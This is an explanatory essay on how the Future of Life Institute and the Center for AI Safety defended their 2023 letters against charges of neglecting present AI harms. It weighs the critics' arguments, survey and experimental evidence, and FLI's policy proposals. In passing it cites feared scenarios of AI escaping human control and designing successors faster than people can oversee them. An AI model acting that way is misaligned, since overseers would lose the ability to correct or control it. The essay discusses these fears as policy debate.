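# How FLI and CAIS defended their 2023 AI letters against the charge of neglecting present harms

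## What did the two letters say, and why were they accused of neglecting present harms?

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits published short texts on the dangers of artificial intelligence, and many of the best-known people in the field signed them. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March, called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) followed on 30 May with a single sentence on the risk of human extinction. FLI has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster, and its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). CAIS is based in California, and its executive director was the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks.

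Critics of both letters objected that warnings about a future catastrophe would take attention, money and regulation away from harms AI systems were already contributing to, including wrongful arrests, discrimination, misinformation and fraud. Most of these critics came from AI ethics, a research community that works on fairness, accountability and the damage AI does now. FLI and CAIS belong to AI safety, which works mostly on severe risks from more advanced systems.

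### The pause letter

FLI staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. In the letter, FLI first argued that AI companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. FLI then asked rhetorically whether we should let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth"; automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; build nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace us; or risk losing control of our civilisation.

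FLI's letter presented misinformation, job loss, the replacement of humans and loss of control as decisions still to be made. The last two were predictions, but misinformation was a present harm in 2023, and job loss was at least a near one. FLI's framing irritated people who had spent years documenting the spread of machine-made falsehoods.

FLI's letter mainly called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The pause did not cover AI development in general, and FLI's FAQ adds that products already on the market could stay in use. Even if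 every company had complied, all the systems already doing harm would therefore have kept running.

Only the letter's other requests could address present harms. FLI wanted research to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and it listed seven governance measures as a minimum. Some of these measures address present harms much more directly than others.

| Measure in the pause letter | Bearing on present harms |
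|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance systems | Direct: people could tell synthetic media from real media |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Direct: victims of existing systems could seek compensation |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Partial: covers lost jobs and damage to democracy, now or later |
| New regulators for AI | Depends on the mandate |
| Auditing and certification | Depends on what auditors test for |
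| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Slight: aimed at the most powerful systems |
| Public money for technical AI safety research | Slight, unless the research also improves current products |

Discrimination, surveillance and the working conditions of the people who label training data appear nowhere in the text.

On 29 March, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and FLI counted 27,565 on 5 May. They included Bengio, Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

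### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asked for much less. In its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS wrote that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. It does not call for a pause or any other policy. A short preamble does mention a wider range of AI risks.

Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of release, counted more than 350 signatories. Bengio and Russell signed again. New signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three company heads had been among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which had asked companies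 like theirs to stop.

### The distraction charge

The earliest objections came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The pause letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and a footnote lists twelve works in support. The first is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Its title refers to how such models string likely words together without understanding them.

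On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They traced the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They accused FLI of addressing none of the harms already under way, and named three: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who had developed post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output.

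The charge that FLI's letter addressed "none" of the present harms is overstated. Its first question is about propaganda, its watermarking proposal is about synthetic media, and its complaint that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions for everyone is about power. The accusation is accurate on labour and data. Gebru and colleagues also made a smaller but telling point about a footnote in which FLI lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" on which society has called a halt. They pointed out that eugenics has done real damage since the nineteenth century and still does.

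The critics agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking and provenance systems, and said they had made them themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions, but they didn't want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted companies to be required to disclose synthetic media, document and publish their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. The last demand is close to FLI's recommendation on liability. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the text before FLI's list of recommendations, where the critics thought alarm about imaginary "digital minds" drowned out the useful proposals.

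Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors and by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, put the point about priorities more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different objection. FLI had cited a paper Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, which argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war by influencing how people make decisions about them. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI did not have to reach human level to do this, and that some important non-existential risks never got "Hollywood-level attention". Dori-Hacohen does not fit easily into either camp, having taken existential risk seriously but still disagreed with the letter's focus. Tegmark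 replied through Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that AI poses real risks involving misinformation, labour and safety, but not in the way that FLI implied.

The extinction statement was simpler to criticize for omitting present harms, because its one sentence names no harm from AI except extinction. In Scientific American, Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," and Alex Hanna of DAIR contrasted it with a list of harms AI products were already causing: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

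Some critics said the pause letter did more than omit present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The US Federal Trade Commission had already warned AI companies a month earlier about making false claims for their products. Myers West counted such overselling among the pressing problems, along with the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft and the effect on creative workers' jobs. Later in 2023, the organisers of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, made a similar argument in a statement that more than 250 members of their community signed. They wrote that policymakers already had tools and should use them.

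Myers West's claim is about cause and effect, and nobody could have had evidence for it in March 2023, when the letter was a few days old. Later that year, in AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast, DC Doesn’t*, on US Senate leader Chuck Schumer's efforts to prepare AI legislation, Myers West claimed more cautiously that fear of future harms "can" distract from action now. At that point Schumer's office had not yet included AI Now in its conversations. This does not show that talk of extinction kept AI Now out, but a test of the charge would have to collect facts of this sort.

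Some critics also asked who gained from the warnings. In a social media post that ForkLog reproduced, Timnit Gebru, first author of the DAIR statement, complained that FLI had cited "Stochastic Parrots" for the opposite of its message. The paper treats the claim that language models have human-competitive intelligence as one of their greatest harms, but FLI cited it in a sentence that makes that claim. According to the DAIR statement, people who imagine a mind behind the text trust the text too much and start to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. Mitchell added that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". The best-known supporter was Elon Musk, whose foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

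The charge of financial self-interest fits the pause letter poorly, because that letter asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work and accept liability. It fits the extinction statement better, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign that without giving anything up, and it advertised the power of what they were building. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the DAIR engineer Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* adds some circumstantial evidence by noting that, around the time Altman signed, he suggested that planned European rules on copyright, privacy and police use of AI might drive OpenAI out of Europe. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial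 from which the AI Now Institute published an extract, describes a wider effect. It argues that if AI looks all-powerful, countries compete to have it, investors pay for it and the case for regulating the industry weakens. All of this concerns the companies' motives or side effects, and is not evidence about what Hendrycks or CAIS wanted.

### What the early signatories feared

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), put the question to signatories of the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*. Their sample was the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories in person.

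Almost none of these people had signed because they hoped for an actual six-month pause. They wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and some of them disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The worries they described were mostly about the present or the near future. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, expected criminals to clone voices for fake kidnappings. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of outsourced content moderators, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner was angry about companies that were about to outgrow states. The DAIR statement had accused FLI of passing over the same three harms: exploited workers, polluted information and concentrated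 power.

Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many interviewees shared the letter's worry about loss of control. They report that a "large majority" did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and that a few did share its existential focus. One of these few, the programmer James Koppel, would give up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. No question on their survey forms mentioned extinction or loss of control by name. A milder version of the worry was common, though. Nearly all the interviewees traced their fears to developers not knowing why their models do what they do. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), explained that such a system pursues the goal as its designers wrote it down, and that they cannot predict what it will come up with.

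Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is small and skewed. About three quarters of the people they wrote to did not take part, MIT is overrepresented, and the design excludes anyone who refused to sign. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when the press had been reporting for weeks on the charge that the letter was a distraction, and this may have encouraged people to stress present harms. Even taken at face value, the interviews are evidence about the signatories, not about FLI, whose staff wrote the letter. They are good evidence that a person could sign it and care a great deal about present harms. They also give the critics some support, since they suggest that the letter gave those harms less space than many of its supporters would have.

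### Four questions for the defence

The distraction charge combines several accusations, and a good response to one can leave the others unanswered. FLI and CAIS had to address four questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

1. Were the authors sincere when they professed concern for present harms? Gebru and colleagues doubted it of FLI, which they tied to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. What FLI and CAIS did before and after the letters counts for more here than what they said under criticism.
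2. Are the two concerns logically compatible? Here the critics themselves supply an example. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, endorsed the FAccT statement and in the same breath quoted a working group for which present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.
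3. Do the policies overlap? This has to be checked measure by measure. A liability law could help a person whom a faulty system has harmed today and also make a company more careful with its next model, while a limit on computing power might do nothing for the victim.
4. Did the warnings displace attention? Only the behaviour of journalists, legislators and funders after March 2023 can settle this. Sincere authors with compatible concerns and sensible policies could still have crowded out other people's work, if newspapers and parliaments took up the talk of extinction and dropped the rest.

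## How did FLI and Tegmark answer the distraction charge, and does the answer hold?

FLI first replied on 31 March 2023, the day the DAIR statement came out, when Tegmark answered the critics through Reuters and FLI published its FAQ. Tegmark answered at greater length in an April essay for TIME and a September interview with MIT Technology Review. Both argued throughout that people can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint.

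### "Not mutually exclusive"

In Reuters, Tegmark responded to researchers who had objected to being cited in a letter they disagreed with. He said that citing researchers means only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule, but FLI's letter breaks it by citing "Stochastic Parrots" in a sentence that the paper's first author had objected to. Tegmark also said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. That only partly answers Mitchell's remark about who benefits, since a donor can gain from a letter without having written it.

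The Future of Life Institute went further on present harms in its FAQ. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, "adverse impact on labor", weaponisation and environmental degradation, and attributed them to AI systems "of any capacity". Discrimination, which the pause letter had left out, came first. The labour item is vaguer and could mean lost jobs or the treatment of the people who label training data. The DAIR critics had their strongest case on the treatment of those workers.

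FLI then named work it said it had supported:

- the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of voluntary guidelines
- the Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading claims about AI
- the European Union's AI Act and its proposed Liability Directive
- arms control for autonomous weapons at the United Nations

These initiatives are the most useful part of FLI's early defence because they were under way before anyone accused the letter of being a distraction. One is also awkward for the critics, because Myers West had cited the FTC's warning about false claims as an example of the enforcement that the letter distracted from, and FLI said it supported the FTC. But the FAQ gives no details of that support, which could have been anything from a press release to years of lobbying.

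FLI also told readers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task, was hype that existing systems were dangerous enough. It cited a 2022 study in which researchers showed that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons, and a news report of a suicide that followed a conversation with a chatbot. This argument for the pause did not depend on superintelligence, although a pause on training would have left that chatbot running.

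FLI concluded that present harms and the dangers of more powerful systems "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It is hard to dispute that one person can care about both, but the distraction charge is about limited attention. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by a group of critics, argues that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from each other about what to attend to. In FLI's defence, limited attention doesn't imply that these two topics compete. A story about extinction might displace a story about interest rates, or it might bring in readers who then learn about wrongful arrests. Whether the two topics do compete is an empirical question, and FLI offered no evidence on it.

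This question was fair to put to FLI in particular, because Tegmark judged the letter by the attention it attracted. He told Semafor's Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed among the letter's successes.

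### The asteroid

Tegmark's fullest reply is his 25 April essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asks readers to imagine an approaching asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He thinks superintelligence, intelligence far beyond the human level, puts us in that position, and that society is responding like the characters in *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satirical film in which gossip and lobbying defeat a workable plan to save the Earth.

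Each heading in the essay is an excuse for inaction, and one reads "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems". Under it, Tegmark lists a dozen other harms, including bias, mass surveillance, job displacement, mental health problems and threats to democracy, and writes, "I support more focus on all of them." But he argues that refusing to discuss superintelligence because of them is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. If superintelligence kills everyone in the coming decades, he writes, "all other risks will stop mattering".

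The analogy works well against people who want the subject dropped, because if the danger is real, silence is a poor response to it. The *Nature* editorial called for dropping the subject in its title, and *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply, quotes the editorial's verdict that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. Most critics, however, wanted different priorities. The analogy works against them only if the danger is probable and near, and they dispute both.

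Tegmark took the 10% from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an earlier survey with a median of 5%. The difference does not change the argument much. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive in 2023, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance to 400 million. At one in a million the figure is 8,000, and extinction becomes one serious problem among many. The argument therefore depends on the probability's order of magnitude, and the asteroid comparison is misleading on this point because astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from observations, while AI researchers were giving opinions about machines that nobody had built.

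Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. They write that surveys of experts collect "personal judgments, not objective data". The best reply I know of comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström.

Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the uncertainty is no excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible, and that critics who call the risk negligible rarely explain why. Some philosophers have since tried to explain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and notes that doubts about the likelihood of such threats make work on other problems relatively more attractive.

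Tegmark's claim about nearness has held up better. He wrote that superintelligence was "even more short-term" than climate change or most people's retirement planning. Häggström notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 had a median three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years, and he proposes dropping the label "long-term". In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a statement that asked Washington to support tools for "pacing" AI development. The statement singled out systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, the same scenario Tegmark's essay had centered on. It is much better evidence of how widely people now share the worry than of how likely extinction is.

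The analogy is also flawed because asteroids and climate change have different causes and different experts, whereas biased software and superintelligence would come from the same industry, be overseen by the same regulators and be covered by the same reporters. This overlap makes competition for attention more likely than in Tegmark's example, but it also makes it more likely that one law could help with both.

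Tegmark supports more focus on every harm in his list, but two sentences later he ranks them all below extinction by saying they would "stop mattering". That phrase is also too strong. Someone wrongly arrested because of a faulty face match has suffered an injustice whatever happens in 2040, and if extinction never comes, the other harms matter throughout. Loi and colleagues accept that work on near-term accountability and long-term safety could inform each other in theory. They argue that this stops happening once people treat existential risks as "categorically more important than present harms", and they blame calculations that multiply a small probability by a practically infinite number of future people. Tegmark's argument about distraction doesn't depend on such a calculation, as the figures for people alive today show, so only their point about ranking applies to him.

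The obvious defence is that ranking one problem above another does not mean neglecting the second. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination but insists that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Hinton ranks the problems as Tegmark does, but does not suggest that the lower-ranked ones might cease to count. Loi and colleagues also give people who care only about extinction a reason to care about the lower-ranked problems, because human rights violations may erode democracy, and weakened democracies may fail to coordinate against existential threats. They concede that this needs empirical research.

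Elsewhere in the essay, Tegmark makes a distraction charge of his own. He complains that most media, politicians and AI researchers "hardly mention" superintelligence, and he partly blames availability bias, which makes it hard to see past an immediate threat to a greater one behind it. So he, too, believes that one AI risk can draw attention away from another. This fits poorly with FLI's assurance that the two concerns can coexist, although Tegmark asks only for more talk about superintelligence, not for less about anything else. Häggström finds that calls for the other side to withdraw come overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

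### "Divide and conquer"

In September 2023 Tegmark told MIT Technology Review that infighting between the two camps helps Big Tech to "divide and conquer". In his interview with Albergotti that month, he described a cause the camps might share. He said lawsuits would come too late for extinction, but there would be "a lot of lesser disasters" before then, and holding companies liable for those would build a culture of safety and buy time for "the even bigger challenges". Victims of the lesser disasters may not mind if legislators were mainly concerned with larger ones. But the remark still treats present harms as secondary, which is what the critics suspected.

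The "divide and conquer" reply does not answer the distraction charge. It concerns the harm done by the quarrel, and the charge could be true even if technology companies enjoy watching people argue about it. The reply also assumes which camps belong together. To AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that too much caution will delay the benefits of AI, and he describes all three ways of pairing two camps against the third. Like Tegmark, he wants AI ethics and AI safety to unite against accelerationism. In a public debate in June 2023, however, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Tegmark. The critic Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism because both have roots in the same futurist movements. Häggström rejects Torres's conclusion but grants that the laboratory heads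 who signed the extinction statement and then raced ahead lend it some support.

The division between AI safety and AI ethics is real. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the two fields as largely parallel tracks. Their network analysis found that 83.1% of collaboration stays within one community, according to bradleclerc's *Closing the Gap*. Five percent of papers account for 85% of the contact between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) distinguishes radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and "critical bridging", and favours the last, with a focus on problems that can connect the fields. Tegmark's appeal rules out confrontation, but the two camps could follow it and still ignore each other.

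### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran them with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

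Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same reading affected ratings of immediate harms. The P values, adjusted for the number of tests, indicate how easily chance alone could produce such a result, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

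| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
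| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and only one, an increase in concern, clearly passes the threshold. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, just misses it, and the larger third study did not reproduce that fall. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation, though the paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. The authors report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

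An earlier student survey by Friedrich, which BlueDot Impact summarises, had a similar result. Students reported more support for solving problems in AI ethics when the survey made AI safety more salient.

But these experiments test a narrow version of the charge. Participants can rate every risk highly, whereas news outlets have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. The researchers also asked directly about immediate harms, which drew attention to the issues that critics say get neglected. And by 2024 the participants had been exposed to a year of headlines about extinction, so any lasting effect of the 2023 coverage would already be present in the control group. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional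 agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, this complicates both sides' assumptions, because extinction messages may be too weak to draw attention away from present harms and may also be a poor way to rouse the public.

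### Did the warnings displace anything in institutions?

Häggström treats AI safety and AI ethics as neighbouring fields. If attention to AI safety rises by *a* and attention to the societal effects of AI as a whole rises by *c*, attention to AI ethics changes by *c* − *a*. If total attention is fixed, *c* is zero and ethics loses as much as safety gains. If the warnings increase total attention by more than safety gains, attention to ethics rises too. The model does not determine which case applies.

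For the months after the letters, Häggström relies on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which compared several measures of attention and resources before and after that spring. AI ethics appears to have gained substantially over the rest of the year. The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the testing of powerful models, but at the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Häggström acknowledges that there are too many confounders to draw strong conclusions about cause. ChatGPT had made all of AI more newsworthy, and AI ethics might have grown more without the warnings.

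Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty for the critics in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for FLI, so this is partly a later reply from the accused. They take the charge to be that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, corporate framing of public discussion around the future, and legislation aimed at future systems. On the first, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused it and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both existential risk and present harms. These are fair objections to anyone who treats the charge as proven, but they don't show that it is false, because the effect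 could exist without anyone having found evidence of it.

AlgorithmWatch's paper at least examines relevant evidence on funding and access to government. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and they name FLI among the influential organisations in AI policy. They also report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to policymakers, which matters when organisations like AI Now were waiting for an invitation. Showing displacement would also require a reason to think that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, or that Heinrich's office dropped something because of Katz. Donors who give to prevent extinction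 might well have spent the money on pandemics instead.

Governments did not stay fixed on extinction either. Brookings observes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, and approves, arguing that resources are limited and more urgent risks should get most of them. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 published reports by US state AI committees and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and that their discussion of risks tended to be cursory. Hopes for AI seem to compete for these committees' attention more strongly than fears about it.

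*Brainrot* (2026) lists legal compliance, corporate incentives and how tangible a threat is among the factors that determine which AI risks companies and academics work on. Companies are likely to prioritise discrimination and hate speech, for instance, because regulations cover them. The paper leaves the size of these effects to future work, but if it is right about compliance, work on present harms depends heavily on which laws get passed.

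## What would FLI's policy proposals have done about present harms?

If companies work mainly on the harms that the law obliges them to address, the laws FLI asked for are better evidence of its concerns than what it told reporters. The fullest list is in FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published on 12 April, three weeks after the pause letter, and revised a week later. Four of its seven recommendations would have applied to the kinds of system that were already hurting people. None dealt with lost jobs or environmental damage.

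The brief starts with present harms. FLI wrote that AI systems were already creating misinformation and amplifying "entrenched discrimination and biases". It also cited news that AI companies were cutting their ethics teams as a sign that they were neglecting safeguards. Extinction comes last in its list of dangers. The DAIR critics accused FLI of addressing none of the harms already under way, which was an overstatement about the pause letter and is wrong about the brief.

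### The seven recommendations

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, including some its developers did not train it for. Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm without proof of negligence.

| Recommendation | What FLI wanted | Main reach |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and certification | Outside auditors approve a system before release if it is general-purpose, took large amounts of computing power to train, or is likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing | Present harms, and the most powerful systems |
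| Control of computing power | Developers complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of it | The most powerful systems |
| National AI agencies | Regulators assess effects on people's rights, act against abuse and require records of incidents | Present harms |
| Liability | Developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI for critical functions, are strictly liable | Present harms, and later ones |
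| Leak prevention | Developers hide watermarks in their models so that they can trace stolen copies | Mixed |
| Safety research | Governments pay for work on making AI controllable, reliable and explainable | Mixed |
| Content and recommendations | Standards show where content comes from, chatbots disclose that they are machines, and AI advisers owe loyalty to their users | Present harms |

FLI's auditing recommendation joined its criteria with "or", so a system had to meet only one of them to need an audit. A credit-scoring program is neither general-purpose nor expensive to train, but FLI would have required an audit because such a program could discriminate against ethnic groups. The United States had only the voluntary NIST framework, and FLI complained that it let organisations simply "accept" the risks they created for everyone else. FLI was less specific about what auditors should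 look for, naming weaponisation and unethical behaviour but mentioning bias only in the credit-scoring example.

The recommendation on content is the least speculative. FLI cited scams that used cloned voices, and described a chatbot that steers people towards a particular airline or a more profitable drug because its developer profits from it. FLI wanted laws that make such systems put the user first. A financial adviser who relied on AI would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial, that the AI met the duties of loyalty and care a human adviser owes.

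The critics have a stronger case against the research recommendation. FLI complained that governments had put their money for AI safety and ethics mostly into "narrow applications", and it wanted at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory to go to technical safety projects. It also asked for more public money overall, so researchers working on biased hiring software would not necessarily have lost grants. But reserving a fixed share of a laboratory's computers for technical safety could have made the two fields compete for them.

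FLI's FAQ had named six harms less than two weeks earlier, and the brief covers them unevenly. It proposes at least one substantial measure against each of discrimination, misinformation and weaponisation. It offers little against the concentration of economic power beyond the rules on chatbots with a conflict of interest, and compulsory audits might even favour companies rich enough to pay for them. The brief proposes nothing on labour or the environment. FLI warned in the introduction that AI could destabilise labour markets, but its recommendations mention workers only as readers of the lessons that the new agencies would publish.

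The brief is weaker on jobs than the pause letter, in which FLI asked for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The brief omits that request, and its seven recommendations include leak prevention instead. It also omits the people who label training data. FLI did say that its recommendations were "by no means exhaustive".

### A wrongful arrest

FLI's example of an incident that agencies should record is a facial recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person. This could happen if police ran a picture from a shop's security camera through face-matching software and it returned the name of a man who had never been in the shop. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a policy platform from the youth organisation Encode Justice, describes "a string of wrongful arrests" in Black communities in the United States and notes that the technology fails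 disproportionately on darker-skinned faces.

Under FLI's brief, the software would have needed an audit because police use it in circumstances that affect people's rights. An auditor might have found that it misidentified dark-skinned people more often, and withheld a certificate until the developer fixed the fault. But FLI would have allowed certification with "residual risks deemed tolerable" as long as the developer disclosed them. Even software that wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons would produce about ten false matches in a search through ten million photographs. The audit would also come before deployment, so it might miss software that the police already owned. And because it would test only the product, it wouldn't stop a detective from treating a match as proof.

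Strict liability would do more for the arrested man, because he would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. FLI wanted it to cover AI for "critical functions", which a footnote defines as those that could materially affect people's wellbeing or rights. FLI also wanted developers and the organisations that deploy their systems to be jointly and severally liable, so he could claim the full sum from either the developer or the police and leave them to divide it. He would still have to show that the software caused the arrest, and the developer would probably blame the officers. He would also have to find out that software was involved. FLI wanted chatbots to identify themselves, but the brief doesn't require police to tell a suspect that a program picked him out.

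An incident record would mostly help future suspects. If ten people in five cities are arrested after false matches by the same product, a national agency can spot a fault that each police force might dismiss as bad luck. FLI did not specify who had to report, and police forces have an obvious reason not to volunteer. The agency could also do more than keep records. FLI took the agency's design from the economist Anton Korinek, who proposed a regulator that could demand impact assessments and act on the findings.

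None of FLI's recommendations would have banned police face matching or any other use of AI. That is a serious gap for anyone who objects to the surveillance itself, since more accurate software would make it more effective. Revanur and colleagues argue that it is "not enough for AI to be fair", because police can use even an unbiased tool in ways that repeat existing patterns of overpolicing. They don't propose a ban on face matching either, but they do want public impact assessments, a right to redress through a court or a public agency, and the power to suspend tools that prove harmful. For the two harms that FLI's proposals didn't address, they recommend a global retraining fund for workers and international action on AI's carbon footprint.

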